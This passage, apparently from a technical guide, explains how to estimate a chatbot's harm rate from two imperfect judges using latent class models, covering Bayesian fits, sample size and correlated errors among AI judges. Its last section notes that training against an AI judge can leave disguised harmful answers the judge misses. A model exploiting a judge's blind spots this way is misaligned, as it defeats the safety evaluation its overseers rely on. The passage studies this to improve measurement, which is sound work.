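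The last expectation step also gives the probability that an answer is harmful for each pattern of verdicts. When only judge A flags an answer, that probability is 18% if the answer came from the newer model and 57% if it came from the older one. A developer who sends flagged answers to human reviewers should therefore expect a much higher proportion of false alarms from the newer, less harmful model.

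### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior* distribution for each parameter, which describes what the developer believes before she sees the tables. Combining the priors with the likelihood gives the *posterior* distribution, which describes what she should believe afterwards. *Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests* (Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal, 1995) applies this approach to problems such as measuring a parasitic infection with a stool examination and a blood test, neither of which is a gold standard.

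*Chapter 7 Multiple populations*, part of an online course on latent class models, gives the two-population version with code. Each model's four counts follow a multinomial distribution, which extends the binomial to more than two outcomes. Each of the six parameters gets a beta prior, a distribution between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters. Beta(1,1) is flat, and Beta(20,1) is equivalent to a flat prior updated with 19 successes and no failures.

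The posterior has no simple formula, so software such as JAGS draws thousands of parameter sets from it. One way to do this, Gibbs sampling, resembles EM, but it draws the number of harmful answers in each cell at random instead of taking the average, and then draws each parameter at random given those numbers. With a flat prior, if 83 of the newer model's 2,000 answers count as harmful in one round, the sampler draws that model's harm rate from Beta(84, 1918). The course runs three such sequences, or *chains*, of 11,000 rounds from different starting values and discards the first 1,000 rounds of each. If the chains don't end up covering the same range of values, the developer can't trust the output.

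With the draws, the developer can easily state the uncertainty of anything she calculates from the parameters. *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (Evans, 2022), which applies the two-test model to machine-learning classifiers, gives this as an advantage over the non-Bayesian methods. For example, to find the probability that the newer model's harm rate is below 5%, she calculates the share of draws in which it is.

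The mirror solution causes a problem that statisticians call *label switching*. With flat priors, the posterior has two equally high peaks, one at a harm rate of about 4% for the newer model and the other at about 96%. If the chains visit both, the average is near 50%, far from either peak. Denwood, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic test evaluation*, recommend keeping only draws in which every test's Youden index is above zero. This is stricter than Hui and Walter's requirement, which applied to only one test.

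The restriction also changes the priors. A sensitivity of 0.9 is compatible with any specificity above 0.1, but a sensitivity of 0.1 is compatible only with specificities above 0.9, so the restriction favors high sensitivities. Denwood and colleagues show that flat priors turn into something like Beta(2,1), whose mean is 0.67 instead of 0.50. The restriction works well for judges clearly better than chance. If a judge's Youden index could plausibly be near zero, the cutoff falls in the middle of the plausible values. *Bayesian Latent Class Models in Malaria Diagnosis* (Gonçalves, Subtil and colleagues, 2012) cites a warning from Stephens that such constraints do not always solve the problem.

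### Whether the prior or the data drives the answer

A Bayesian program will return an estimate even when the data can't determine one. The developer can check for this by plotting each parameter's prior and posterior on the same axes, as in *Chapter 5 Two imperfect tests* from the same course. If the two curves nearly coincide, the data have added very little information. She should also refit the model with different priors and see whether the estimated harm rates change.

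Bronsvoort, Bagninbom and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, made the second check on results from 1,473 cattle. Their prior for the sensitivity of a commercial antibody test was Beta(20,1), which puts 97.5% of its weight above 0.83. The posterior mean was 0.854, with a 95% interval from 0.655 to 0.991. The interval extends far below 0.83, so the prior alone cannot have determined the estimate.

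The prior distorts the estimates most when the data come from a single population. Johnson, Gastwirth and Pearson (2001), in *Screening without a "gold standard"*, discuss a published Bayesian method for two tests on one population and note that its standard errors may not shrink as the sample grows. In the developer's first example, even a million answers would only confine the posterior to the range of harm rates that fit the data, and the prior would still determine its shape within that range. For this reason, *Bayesian sample size determination for prevalence and diagnostic test studies* examines how accurate the estimates can become as the sample size approaches infinity. Johnson and colleagues show that sampling two populations removes this problem, so the estimates keep improving with more data.

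When the data are informative, the choice between likelihood and Bayesian fitting matters little. Lewis and Torgerson report that a Bayesian analysis with little or no prior knowledge often gives results extremely close to maximum likelihood. The two differ most in cases like the one with impossible sensitivities, where maximum likelihood puts both sensitivities at exactly 1. A Bayesian fit spreads them over a range below 1, so the developer can see how uncertain they are. This is a good reason to prefer the Bayesian fit when samples are small or the two populations have similar harm rates, as long as she reports the priors.

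### Several answers to the same prompt

The likelihood above treats the 2,000 answers from each model as independent. But developers often collect several answers per prompt, and answers to the same prompt tend to be alike, because one prompt may produce harmful answers almost every time and another almost never. *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae*, a paper on a pig disease, makes the general point that a latent class model should match the structure of the data, such as the grouping of animals into herds.

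Suppose the newer model's 2,000 answers are ten answers to each of 200 prompts, and the correlation in true harmfulness between two answers to the same prompt is 0.3. The standard formula for clustered samples multiplies the variance of a simple harm rate by 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. Even with perfect labels, the 2,000 answers would then give only as much precision as about 540 unrelated ones. Standard errors calculated without accounting for the shared prompts will be much too small.

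The simplest remedy is to resample whole prompts, because resampling single answers would hide the dependence between answers to the same prompt. The developer draws 200 prompts at random with replacement, keeps all ten answers to each one and both judges' verdicts, rebuilds the tables and refits the model. She repeats this a thousand times or more, and the spread of the estimates shows their uncertainty. If both models answered the same prompts, she should draw the same prompts for both. She must also choose between the two mirror solutions by the same rule every time, or some refits will reverse the classes.

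She could instead include the prompts in the model. *Chapter 7 Multiple populations* describes a version by Hanson and colleagues for cattle herds, in which each herd's prevalence is drawn from a common distribution. Applying it to prompts requires the strong assumption that the judges are equally accurate on every prompt.

### How precise the estimates are

From here on, each answer comes from a different prompt. The *delta method* gives approximate standard errors. It works out how much each estimate would change if one of the observed proportions changed slightly, and combines this with how much the proportions vary by chance. In large samples it agrees with Hui and Walter's approach, which uses the curvature of the likelihood. For the developer's design the results are:

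| | True value | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate, newer model | 4% | 0.77 |
| Harm rate, older model | 20% | 1.7 |
| Sensitivity of A | 85% | 4.4 |
| Sensitivity of B | 70% | 4.4 |
| Specificity of A | 95% | 0.73 |
| Specificity of B | 97% | 0.54 |

A typical 95% interval for the newer model's harm rate therefore runs from about 2.5% to 5.5%. With perfect labels on the same 2,000 answers, the standard error would be 0.44 percentage points. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, the judges' verdicts estimate this rate about as precisely as 650 perfect labels would.

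The same verdicts also estimate the older model's rate about as well as 570 perfect labels would. In all, the 8,000 verdicts are about as informative as 1,200 perfect labels. If the developer could buy trustworthy labels for less than about six times the average price of a verdict, she would do better to buy them than to use the latent class model, which also needs assumptions that perfect labels don't.

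The loss can be much smaller than this. In Hui and Walter's tuberculosis data, the estimated prevalence in the school district was 2.68%, with a standard error of 0.71 percentage points. The standard error would have been 0.69 points if the true status of all 555 people had been known. Both tests had a Youden index above 0.95, and the prevalences in the two populations were 69 points apart.

### The gap between the harm rates

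The developer's precision depends above all on how different her two populations are. The next table keeps everything else the same and changes only the older model's harm rate:

| Harm rate, older model | Standard error of the newer model's 4% | Equivalent number of perfect labels | Answers per model needed for a standard error of 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.66 points | 890 | 1,500 |
| 20% | 0.77 points | 650 | 2,000 |
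| 10% | 1.2 points | 260 | 5,000 |
| 6% | 2.9 points | 45 | 29,000 |

The model's information about the judges comes from the rise in their flag rates between the two populations. When the older model's harm rate is 20%, judge A's flag rate rises by 12.8 points, with a standard error of 1.1. When the harm rate is 6%, the rise is 1.6 points with a standard error of 0.9, so the developer can barely detect it. All the later steps divide by these rises. At 6%, she would learn more about the newer model from 50 perfect labels than from both judges' verdicts on 4,000 answers.

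Widening the gap from 16 points to 36 improves the estimate only modestly, because at 16 points the newer model's sample already accounts for 84% of the variance in its estimated harm rate. Both judges flagged only about 50 answers in that sample. Shifting some of the sampling to the newer model, with 2,800 answers from it and 1,200 from the older one, lowers the standard error slightly, from 0.77 to 0.72 points.

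Simulations in *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) also show that the size of the gap in prevalence affects precision, and published calculations show an equally large effect on the sample size needed. *Chapter 15 Sample size*, from the same online course, considers two tests with sensitivities and specificities of 0.90, where researchers want to estimate the first test's accuracy to within 10 points. They need 218 individuals if the two populations have prevalences of 10% and 70%, but 14,356 if the prevalences are 10% and 20%.

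Weak tests raise the required sample sizes further. epiR's *Sample size to validate a diagnostic test*, a function for the statistical language R, includes an example about a bowel infection in cattle. The two populations have prevalences of 9.3% and 20.4%, and the two tests have sensitivities of only 0.349 and 0.534. Researchers would need 63,887 cattle to estimate both tests' accuracy to within 5 percentage points.

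The choice of second judge also affects the required sample size, and for rare harm the judge's specificity matters most. With prevalences of 10% and 50%, *Chapter 15 Sample size* finds that raising the second test's specificity from 0.70 to 1 cuts the required sample from 1,664 to 218. Raising its sensitivity by the same amount cuts it only from 851 to 420. When most of the sample is healthy, a test with many false positives obscures the informative cases in which both tests are positive. A developer choosing between a crowd vote that flags harm sparingly and one that flags it readily should usually choose the first.

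All these calculations are approximate, and they are least reliable when the gap is small. For example, a standard error of 2.9 points on a rate of 4% implies an interval from −1.7% to 9.7%, but a rate can't be negative. Simulation is safer. Rydevik, Innocent and McKendrick (2018), in *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, used it to plan a trial of a cattle tuberculosis test, with prevalences of 5% and 20% before vaccination. For each scenario, they generated 1,000 artificial data sets of 10,000 to 100,000 animals and fitted the model to each one. They then counted how often the lower end of the 95% interval for at least one test's specificity was above 99.85%, the level that would make the test worth using. They concluded that a useful estimate of a near-perfect specificity requires a very large sample.

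The developer can similarly aim for the whole interval for the newer model to lie below 5%. Even though the true rate is 4%, 2,000 answers per model are too few, because she would succeed only about one time in four by the normal approximation.

### Why sensitivity is hard to estimate when harm is rare

In the developer's example, the standard errors of the sensitivities are six to eight times those of the specificities. One reason is that sensitivity concerns only harmful answers, which make up 480 of the 4,000. Another is that the developer doesn't know which answers are harmful. If she did, the standard error of judge A's sensitivity would be 1.6 points instead of 4.4.

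Judge A flags 8.2% of the newer model's answers, where the harm rate is 4%, and 21% of the older model's, where it is 20%. Its sensitivity is the flag rate it would have if every answer were harmful, so the developer has to extend the line through these two points from a harm rate of 20% to 100%, which is five times the distance between them. If the harm rates are held fixed, an error of one percentage point in the older model's flag rate becomes an error of six points in the sensitivity. Specificity requires much less extrapolation because it depends on the flag rate at a harm rate of zero, only 4 points below the newer model's harm rate.

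When harm is rare in both populations, the gap between their harm rates must be small, and the extrapolation becomes too imprecise to be useful. With harm rates of 4% and 6%, the same one-point error grows to 48 points. The delta method gives a standard error of 34 points for judge A's sensitivity, but only 2.1 points for its specificity.

Real studies show the same imbalance. In the study of Cameroonian cattle, the interval for the commercial test's sensitivity was 34 points wide, while the interval for its specificity was less than 3 points wide. Bronsvoort and colleagues attributed this to the small number of positive animals. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* (Bronsvoort, Toft and colleagues, 2006), an earlier Cameroonian study, fitted three tests together and estimated the sensitivity of one weak test at 26% in young cattle. The estimate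 shifted when they paired that test with either of the other two alone, and they suggest that its poor sensitivity and the small sample may explain the shift.

A poor estimate of sensitivity also distorts the estimated harm rate. Most answers flagged by both judges are harmful, so the data largely determine the product of the harm rate and the two sensitivities. If the model overestimates the sensitivities, it underestimates the harm rate, which is the more dangerous error for a release decision.

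A Bayesian fit has the same problem. A flat prior on sensitivity, restricted to a Youden index above zero, has a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. With harm rates of 4% and 20%, sensitivity can be estimated from the data much more precisely than that, and the prior hardly matters. With 4% and 6%, the data are less informative than the prior, so the posterior for sensitivity would mostly reflect the developer's assumptions. Gonçalves and colleagues cite Gustafson's finding that an identifiable two-population model can need a very large sample to give reasonable answers, while a moderate amount of prior information can be enough to get them from a model that is not identifiable. If a developer's two models are both fairly safe, a well-founded prior on the judges' sensitivity may improve the estimates more than another 10,000 verdicts would.

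## Choosing two judges whose errors are unrelated

If the two judges tend to make the same mistakes, conditional independence fails and the estimates are biased. Collecting more verdicts reduces sampling error but not this bias, so the estimates get closer to the wrong values as the sample grows.

### What shared errors do to the estimates

The newer chatbot's sample contains 1,920 harmless answers. Judge A wrongly flags 96 of them and judge B wrongly flags 58. If their errors are unrelated, about 3 answers fall into both groups. The *error correlation* measures how far the overlap exceeds this. It is the ordinary correlation between the two judges' errors within one class, with each verdict scored 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. At a correlation of 0.5, 39 answers fall into both groups.

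The next table applies the closed-form solution to the developer's two populations, whose true harm rates are 4% and 20%.

| Error correlation | Newer model's harm rate | Older model's harm rate | Sensitivity of A and B | Specificity of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (true values) | 4.0% | 20.0% | 85%, 70% | 95%, 97% |
| 0.5 on harmless answers | 7.2% | 22.7% | 85%, 70% | 97.8%, 99.3% |
| 0.5 on harmful answers | 3.5% | 17.4% | 97.2%, 80.2% | 95%, 97% |
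| 0.5 on both | 6.0% | 19.5% | 96.9%, 79.9% | 97.4%, 99.0% |

Every row reproduces its own data exactly, so the fit gives no sign that anything is wrong.

Shared false alarms inflate the estimated harm rates because the latent class model can attribute most double flags only to harm. The newer model's sample has 86 double flags instead of 50, which raises the estimated number of harmful answers to 144 when the true number is 80. The estimated false alarm rates are also low. Shared misses lower the estimated harm rates. The judges agree on harmful answers more often than independent judges with the same sensitivities would, so the fit overestimates the sensitivities and accounts for the flags with fewer harmful answers.

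In the second and third rows, half of the estimated error rates are still correct. In the geometric picture, shared false alarms move the "all harmless" point off the surface of independence but leave the "all harmful" point on it, so the estimated sensitivities are correct. Shared misses move only the "all harmful" point, so the estimated specificities are correct. They also shrink both estimated harm rates by the same factor, so the estimated improvement from the older model to the newer one is still fivefold. With shared false alarms, it is only about threefold.

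Much weaker correlations matter too. A correlation of 0.1 on harmless answers raises the newer model's estimate from 4% to 4.7%, an increase of almost one standard error with 2,000 answers per model. A correlation of 0.2 raises it to 5.3%. A developer who wants to show that the rate is below 5% would then fail no matter how many answers she collected.

### How errors come to be shared

Two judges can share errors even if neither influences the other, if some harmless answers look more harmful than others to both of them. Suppose a tenth of the harmless answers concern alarming topics, such as a history of poisoning cases. Judge A wrongly flags 41% of these and 1% of the rest, and judge B wrongly flags 21% and 1%. Their overall specificities are still 95% and 97%, and their errors are unrelated within each group. Across all harmless answers, however, their errors have a correlation of 0.19,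 which is enough to raise the newer model's estimated harm rate from 4% to 5.3%.

Misleading surface cues can make an item hard for several models at once. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds that models that get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes this to wrong options that look attractive. A harm verdict has only one wrong option, so the 87% figure doesn't apply to harm judges, but misleading cues may well lead them to make the same errors too. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the law questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%.

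Harm can also be hard for both judges to see. If a quarter of the harmful answers contain errors that only a chemist would notice, both judges may flag those answers no more often than harmless ones. The design would then count them as harmless and estimate harm rates of 3% and 15%.

Shared training is another likely cause. Models learn from overlapping text, and developers sometimes train one model on another's outputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares many models on public benchmarks and finds that some pairs are alike for an obvious reason, such as a vision model built on a text model from the same family. But two other models, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, despite having no publicly stated connection. A developer therefore can't establish from documentation that two judges are unrelated.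 The paper also finds that more accurate models agree more in their errors, so choosing two accurate judges makes related errors more likely.

### One model sampled twice

The easiest way to get a second verdict is to run the same language model on the same answer again. Although the model's output varies from run to run, both verdicts can share the same errors, so the second run may not be suitable as judge B.

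If judge A gives the same verdict both times on every answer, the latent class model estimates an error rate of zero for both sets of verdicts. The estimated harm rates are then the raw flag rates, 8.2% and 21%, which the developer was trying to correct. If the errors in the two sets of verdicts have a correlation of 0.7 in both classes, the estimates are 7.3% and 20.8%, which are hardly better.

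A correlation of 0.7 is realistic. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez collected 52,500 judgments from seven open-weight models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. The models judged whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer, and human labels served as the ground truth. Each model rated 250 items, 150 from a balanced benchmark and 100 from a harder one, ten times under each of three prompts.

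For items with the same true status, the correlation between two ratings of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 on the balanced benchmark. The formula for clustered samples converts this into an effective number of independent ratings:

effective ratings = N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

Ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Under the formula, this effective number can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation, however many ratings one collects. For the most correlated model under the benchmark's standard prompt, going from ten ratings to twenty would raise it only from 1.116 to 1.123. The correlation had no apparent relation to the model's size or family. The models' own ratings of each item's difficulty explained at most 35% of the excess variation, and usually much less.

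Zhang and Martinez then fitted a latent class model that treats the ten ratings as independent. It has one judge and one population, and it gets its extra information from the repeated ratings. They call it the binomial model because it assumes that the number of positive ratings follows a binomial distribution within each class. They tested it in 42 settings, which combined seven models, three prompts and two benchmarks. None of its 95% intervals for the *false acceptance rate*, the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts, contained the value computed from human labels. It also underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings, by a median of 31 percentage points.

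This happens because correlated ratings are usually unanimous. If its errors were independent, a judge that accepts 15% of wrong answers would almost never accept the same one ten times in a row. A real judge often does, because it makes the same mistake each time. Under the binomial model, an answer accepted ten times is almost certainly right, so the judge's estimated error rate is close to zero.

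The proposed fix is a *beta-binomial* model, which gives every item its own probability of acceptance, drawn from a beta distribution whose average depends on whether the item is truly positive. One extra parameter describes how much these probabilities vary, which determines the correlation between ratings. On the balanced benchmark, the 95% intervals for the prevalence and the false acceptance rate then covered the truth in 90% of settings. The intervals for the false acceptance rate became about twelve times wider, averaging 53 percentage points. Intervals that wide are of little use for many purposes, but they reflect how little can be learned from ten ratings.

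The repair also has limits. On the harder benchmark, coverage for the false acceptance rate was only 57%. Most of the failures there came from seven settings in which the judge's Youden index was zero or negative, so the assumption that it beats chance was false. The model also needs at least five ratings per item, because with four, two different sets of values can fit equally well. Very high correlations defeat it even then. The authors simulated 250 items with ten ratings each and a true total error rate of 25%:

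| Correlation between ratings | Bias of the binomial model | Bias of the beta-binomial model | Beta-binomial interval covers the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 points | −0.2 points | 96% |
| 0.50 | −8.7 points | −1.6 points | 88% |
| 0.75 | −16.8 points | −10.0 points | 56% |
| 0.90 | −21.7 points | −18.7 points | 36% |

The correlations measured on real models cover most of this range. At a correlation of exactly 1, each item gives only one independent verdict, and no number of repetitions can identify the error rates. The study covers one kind of task and no proprietary models, so its exact figures may not apply to harm judgments. But the correlation was high in all seven models, so a developer would need good evidence before assuming that her model is an exception.

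### Two different AI models

Using a model from another company should help, but recent measurements suggest it helps less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label from 100 human annotators counted as correct. On the main data set of 1,000 items, the average error correlation between two models was 0.39, and the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges.

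Choosing models from different families made little difference. Pairs from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, against an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and sampling at a higher temperature had almost no effect. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

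Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on a different task, choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a general benchmark. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56 on those pairs and 0.60 on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of human preferences collected for safety training. If errors in harm verdicts were as strongly correlated, the developer's estimates would have biases close to those in the worst rows of the table of biases.

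They should be applied with caution for two reasons. First, they pool all items, whereas the two-population design requires separate correlations for harmful and harmless outputs. Pooling can create a correlation where neither class has one. The developer's two judges both err more often on harmful answers, so on the older model's outputs their pooled error correlation would be 0.06 even if their errors were unrelated within each class. That is too small to account for values near 0.5. Kohli also analysed the items separately by correct label, and the errors remained strongly correlated. The nine judges were equivalent to between 1.85 and 2.40 independent ones, depending on the label.

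The second reason is potentially more serious. When a reference label is wrong, every judge that gets the item right is counted as wrong, so the judges appear to make the same error. If 5% of the labels were wrong, two judges that each err on 3% of items, independently of each other, would appear to be 92% accurate and to have an error correlation of 0.59, which is close to what the study found. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of label errors by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, and the average correlation barely changed. But the ten open-weight judges in this test were wrong more than a third of the time, and a few bad labels affect the correlation much less for judges like these.

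Wrong labels probably don't explain everything, because they would also raise the correlation between strong and weak judges. That correlation was only 0.07 on RewardBench, though the published averages imply about 0.16 on the safety data. Pairing a frontier model with a small open-weight one would therefore reduce bias, but it would also make the estimate less precise. The open-weight judges were right only about 66% of the time on a task where guessing gives 50%. A harm judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 66% would have a Youden index of 0.32, less than half of judge B's 0.67. It would flag about a third of all harmless answers, and a second judge with low specificity greatly increases the sample needed when harm is rare.

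### A toxicity panel with known labels

Data from an older panel can show how shared errors affect a harm estimate in practice. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* reports the verdicts of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 on 1,000 responses, along with labels settled by experts, who found 650 responses toxic and 350 non-toxic. These models are several generations old, so their error rates are only of historical interest.

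| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.795 | 0.871 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.662 | 0.849 |
| Claude-2 | 0.345 | 0.863 |

All three judges missed 92 of the toxic responses (14.2%). If their errors were unrelated, they would all have missed about 30 (4.5%, the product of their individual miss rates, 0.205 × 0.338 × 0.655). All three also flagged 15 of the non-toxic responses (4.3%), where independence predicts about one (0.3%). The distribution of votes within each class implies that the average error correlation between two judges was about 0.29 on toxic responses and 0.37 on non-toxic ones.

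Three judges are enough to fit the conditional independence model to one population without the experts' labels, so we can check its estimates against those labels. The model reproduces the published verdict patterns exactly, and every estimate lies between 0 and 1. But the estimated share of toxic responses is 51%, while the experts found 65%. The estimated sensitivity is 97% for GPT-4 and 87% for GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 80% and 66% when measured against the experts' labels. Sampling error on 1,000 responses is much too small to explain a 14-point gap in the toxicity rate.

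The error is dangerous because a developer who relied on this fit would have underestimated the toxicity and believed that her judges caught nearly all of it. The estimate here is too low, whereas in the two-population design an equal correlation in both classes pushed the estimate of the 4% harm rate up. They differ mainly because toxic responses are common in this sample, so the shared misses outnumber the shared false alarms. When harm is rare, shared false alarms are usually the larger problem.

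GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, both OpenAI models, had an average within-class correlation of about 0.52, while each had a correlation of only about 0.2 with Anthropic's Claude-2. These figures are estimated by comparing each pair's agreement rate with the rate expected if their errors were unrelated. Choosing a judge from a different developer helped with these models, unlike in the studies of newer ones. But Claude-2 was also by far the weakest of the three judges, so its lower correlation with the others may be another case in which a strong and a weak judge share fewer errors.

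### An AI judge with crowd raters

Hui and Walter wanted the two tests in a pair to have unrelated bases. A person and a language model come closer to this than two language models do. But the evidence for this pairing is mostly indirect, and direct measurements of how often AI judges and crowd raters make the same mistakes are hard to find.

Some evidence suggests that people's errors are less correlated than models' errors. Kohli estimated that ten human labels per item are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the data set. This corresponds to an error correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16 between two people, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 between models on the same data. The estimate assumes that annotators are interchangeable, and it treats the majority view of those same annotators as the correct label. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation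 of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. But an unexpected outcome pushes all forecasters' errors in the same direction, so the 0.77 is weak evidence about harm labels.

These figures compare people with people and models with models, but the developer needs to know whether a person and a model misjudge the same answers. In Kohli's data, the items on which people disagreed were also, to a modest degree, the ones on which models disagreed (rank correlation 0.30), so some answers are hard for both. But when Kohli simulated judges that were independent apart from this shared difficulty, the difficulty accounted for only 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, or 14% with a finer measure of difficulty. Most of the models' shared errors must have had some other cause, which may not affect people.

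The crowd and the AI judge could still make the same errors. Both may react to the same alarming words. If the developer trained the AI judge on crowd labels, it may have learned the crowd's habits. If she gives both judges the same flawed definition of harm, both will apply it.

A newer problem is that crowd raters may consult an AI model themselves. Suppose judge B copies judge A's verdict on one answer in five, while its other verdicts remain unrelated to judge A's. Judge B's sensitivity rises from 70% to 73%, but the error correlation on harmless answers also rises, from 0 to 0.24. The design now estimates harm rates of 5.3% and 20.4%, so the newer model would appear to exceed the 5% limit because of the copied verdicts. The effect is smaller if the raters consult a different model, but the correlations between current models suggest that it won't disappear.

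The developer should therefore hide judge A's verdicts from the raters and do what she can to stop them from pasting answers into a chatbot. Raters with a Youden index of 0.67 whose errors are unrelated to judge A's are more useful for this design than slightly more accurate raters who rely on AI.

### Models that allow shared errors

If she can't find two judges with unrelated errors, she can include the dependence in the latent class model. The most direct way is to add covariances, as Vacek (1985) did for diagnostic tests in *The Effect of Conditional Dependence on the Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests*. The share of outputs that both judges flag becomes

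among harmful outputs: Se(A) × Se(B) + c1

among harmless outputs: (1 − Sp(A)) × (1 − Sp(B)) + c0

Here c1 and c0 are the covariances between the two judges' verdicts within each class. They are zero when the errors are unrelated. They also have upper limits, because the number of outputs both judges flag can't exceed the number flagged by the judge that flags fewer. For the developer's judges, c0 can be at most 0.03 − 0.0015 = 0.0285.

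With these two terms there are eight unknowns, but two judges on two populations still supply only six free proportions, so the missing information has to come from outside the data. *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests* (Dendukuri and Joseph, 2001) uses prior distributions. The posterior then depends partly on those priors, however large the sample is.

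A simpler approach is to fix the correlation at several plausible values and solve for the harm rates each time. Take the tables that the developer would get if the errors were in fact unrelated. She doesn't know this, so she tries different correlations on harmless answers while assuming that the misses are unrelated:

| Assumed correlation on harmless answers | Newer model's harm rate | Older model's harm rate |
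|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 19.4% |
| 0.2 | 2.1% | 18.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.5% | 17.1% |

At a correlation of 0.32, the newer model's estimated harm rate falls to zero, and all of its flags could be false alarms. The older model's estimate is much more stable because false alarms can't explain most of its double flags. Since measured correlations between AI models often exceed 0.3, a developer who uses two AI judges on rare harm can't rule out much with this method. With a crowd vote, she might be able to justify a correlation between 0 and 0.1, which puts the estimate between 3.2% and 4.0%.

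A model with *shared random effects* instead gives every output a hidden score for how difficult or misleading it is, and all judges are more likely to err when the score is high. The judges' errors are unrelated only among outputs with the same class and the same score. The beta-binomial model works similarly for repeated ratings by one judge. With two judges, a random effect is no easier to estimate than a covariance, because the data show only how often the two agree. With many judges, it needs fewer parameters than a separate covariance for each pair, because one hidden score can account for all the correlations. But a single score can be too restrictive. In the toxicity panel, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had much more in common with each other than with Claude-2, so a score that affected all three equally would not have fitted.

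*Ising models*, which physicists developed to describe magnets, give each pair of judges its own link. Writing v = 1 for a judge that flags an output and v = 0 for one that clears it, the logarithm of the probability of a set of verdicts within one class is

constant + sum over judges of h(j) × v(j) + sum over pairs of w(j,k) × v(j) × v(k)

The value h(j) describes how readily judge j flags outputs, and a positive w(j,k) makes judges j and k more likely to flag the same output. If all the w values are zero, the errors are unrelated. For two judges whose w can differ between the classes, this model is the covariance model in another form, with the same eight unknowns.

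Adding judges provides the extra information but also adds pairs. In a single population, four judges give 15 free proportions, which equals the number of unknowns if each pair's w is the same in both classes. If w can differ between the classes, five judges are needed for the two numbers to match, at 31 each. Matching numbers don't guarantee that the values are identifiable, and the developer would still need enough outputs to estimate them all. With ten judges, there are 66 unknowns if each pair's w is the same in both classes and 111 if it can differ, compared with 21 under conditional independence.

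Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, tried this with ten AI judges on online comments. They fitted the models to 3,000 comments without using the labels, then measured how often each model classified comments correctly. The fuller Ising model was right 79.2% of the time and the simpler one 78.0%. A weighted vote that assumed unrelated errors was right 69.4% of the time, no better than a plain majority vote. The sample had more borderline comments than ordinary data because they sampled evenly across levels of disagreement among human annotators.

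The ten-point gain is large, and the method needed no labels, but it needed ten judges and thousands of comments. The test measured whether individual comments received the right label. A model can improve on that measure and still misstate the harm rate if its remaining errors are mostly in one direction. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* more cautiously leaves the dependence between judges' errors unrestricted and uses outside evidence on accuracy to bound the rate.

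## Choosing two populations on which the judges are equally accurate

The two-population design estimates one sensitivity and one specificity for each judge and assumes that they apply to both populations. Scoring every answer with the same AI model and judging prompt does not guarantee this constant accuracy, because a judge's sensitivity in a population is an average over the harmful outputs there, and some harmful outputs are easier to recognise than others. Whether the populations are answers from two chatbots or answers to two sets of prompts, the harmful answers in one must on average be as easy to recognise as those in the other, and the harmless answers must on average be as easy to clear.

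Suppose that 16% of the older model's answers are openly harmful and 4% contain disguised harm, such as working instructions inside a short story. Judge A flags 95% of the open harms and 45% of the disguised ones, and judge B flags 80% and 30%. Their sensitivities on the older model are therefore 0.85 and 0.70, as before. Safety training then cuts open harm by 90%, to 1.6% of the newer model's answers, but cuts disguised harm by only 40%, to 2.4%. The newer model's harm rate is 4%, also as before. But most of its harmful answers are disguised, so judge A's sensitivity falls to 0.65 and judge B's to 0.50, even though the judges themselves haven't changed.

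The design needs a large gap between the harm rates, but safety training, adversarial prompts and a change of topic, which can all produce one, can also change what the harm looks like. Training is a particular concern if the developer used an AI judge to decide which answers to reward, because the harmful answers that remain are then likely to be the ones that judge missed. If judge A is the same model or a closely related one, its sensitivity may fall more than judge B's.

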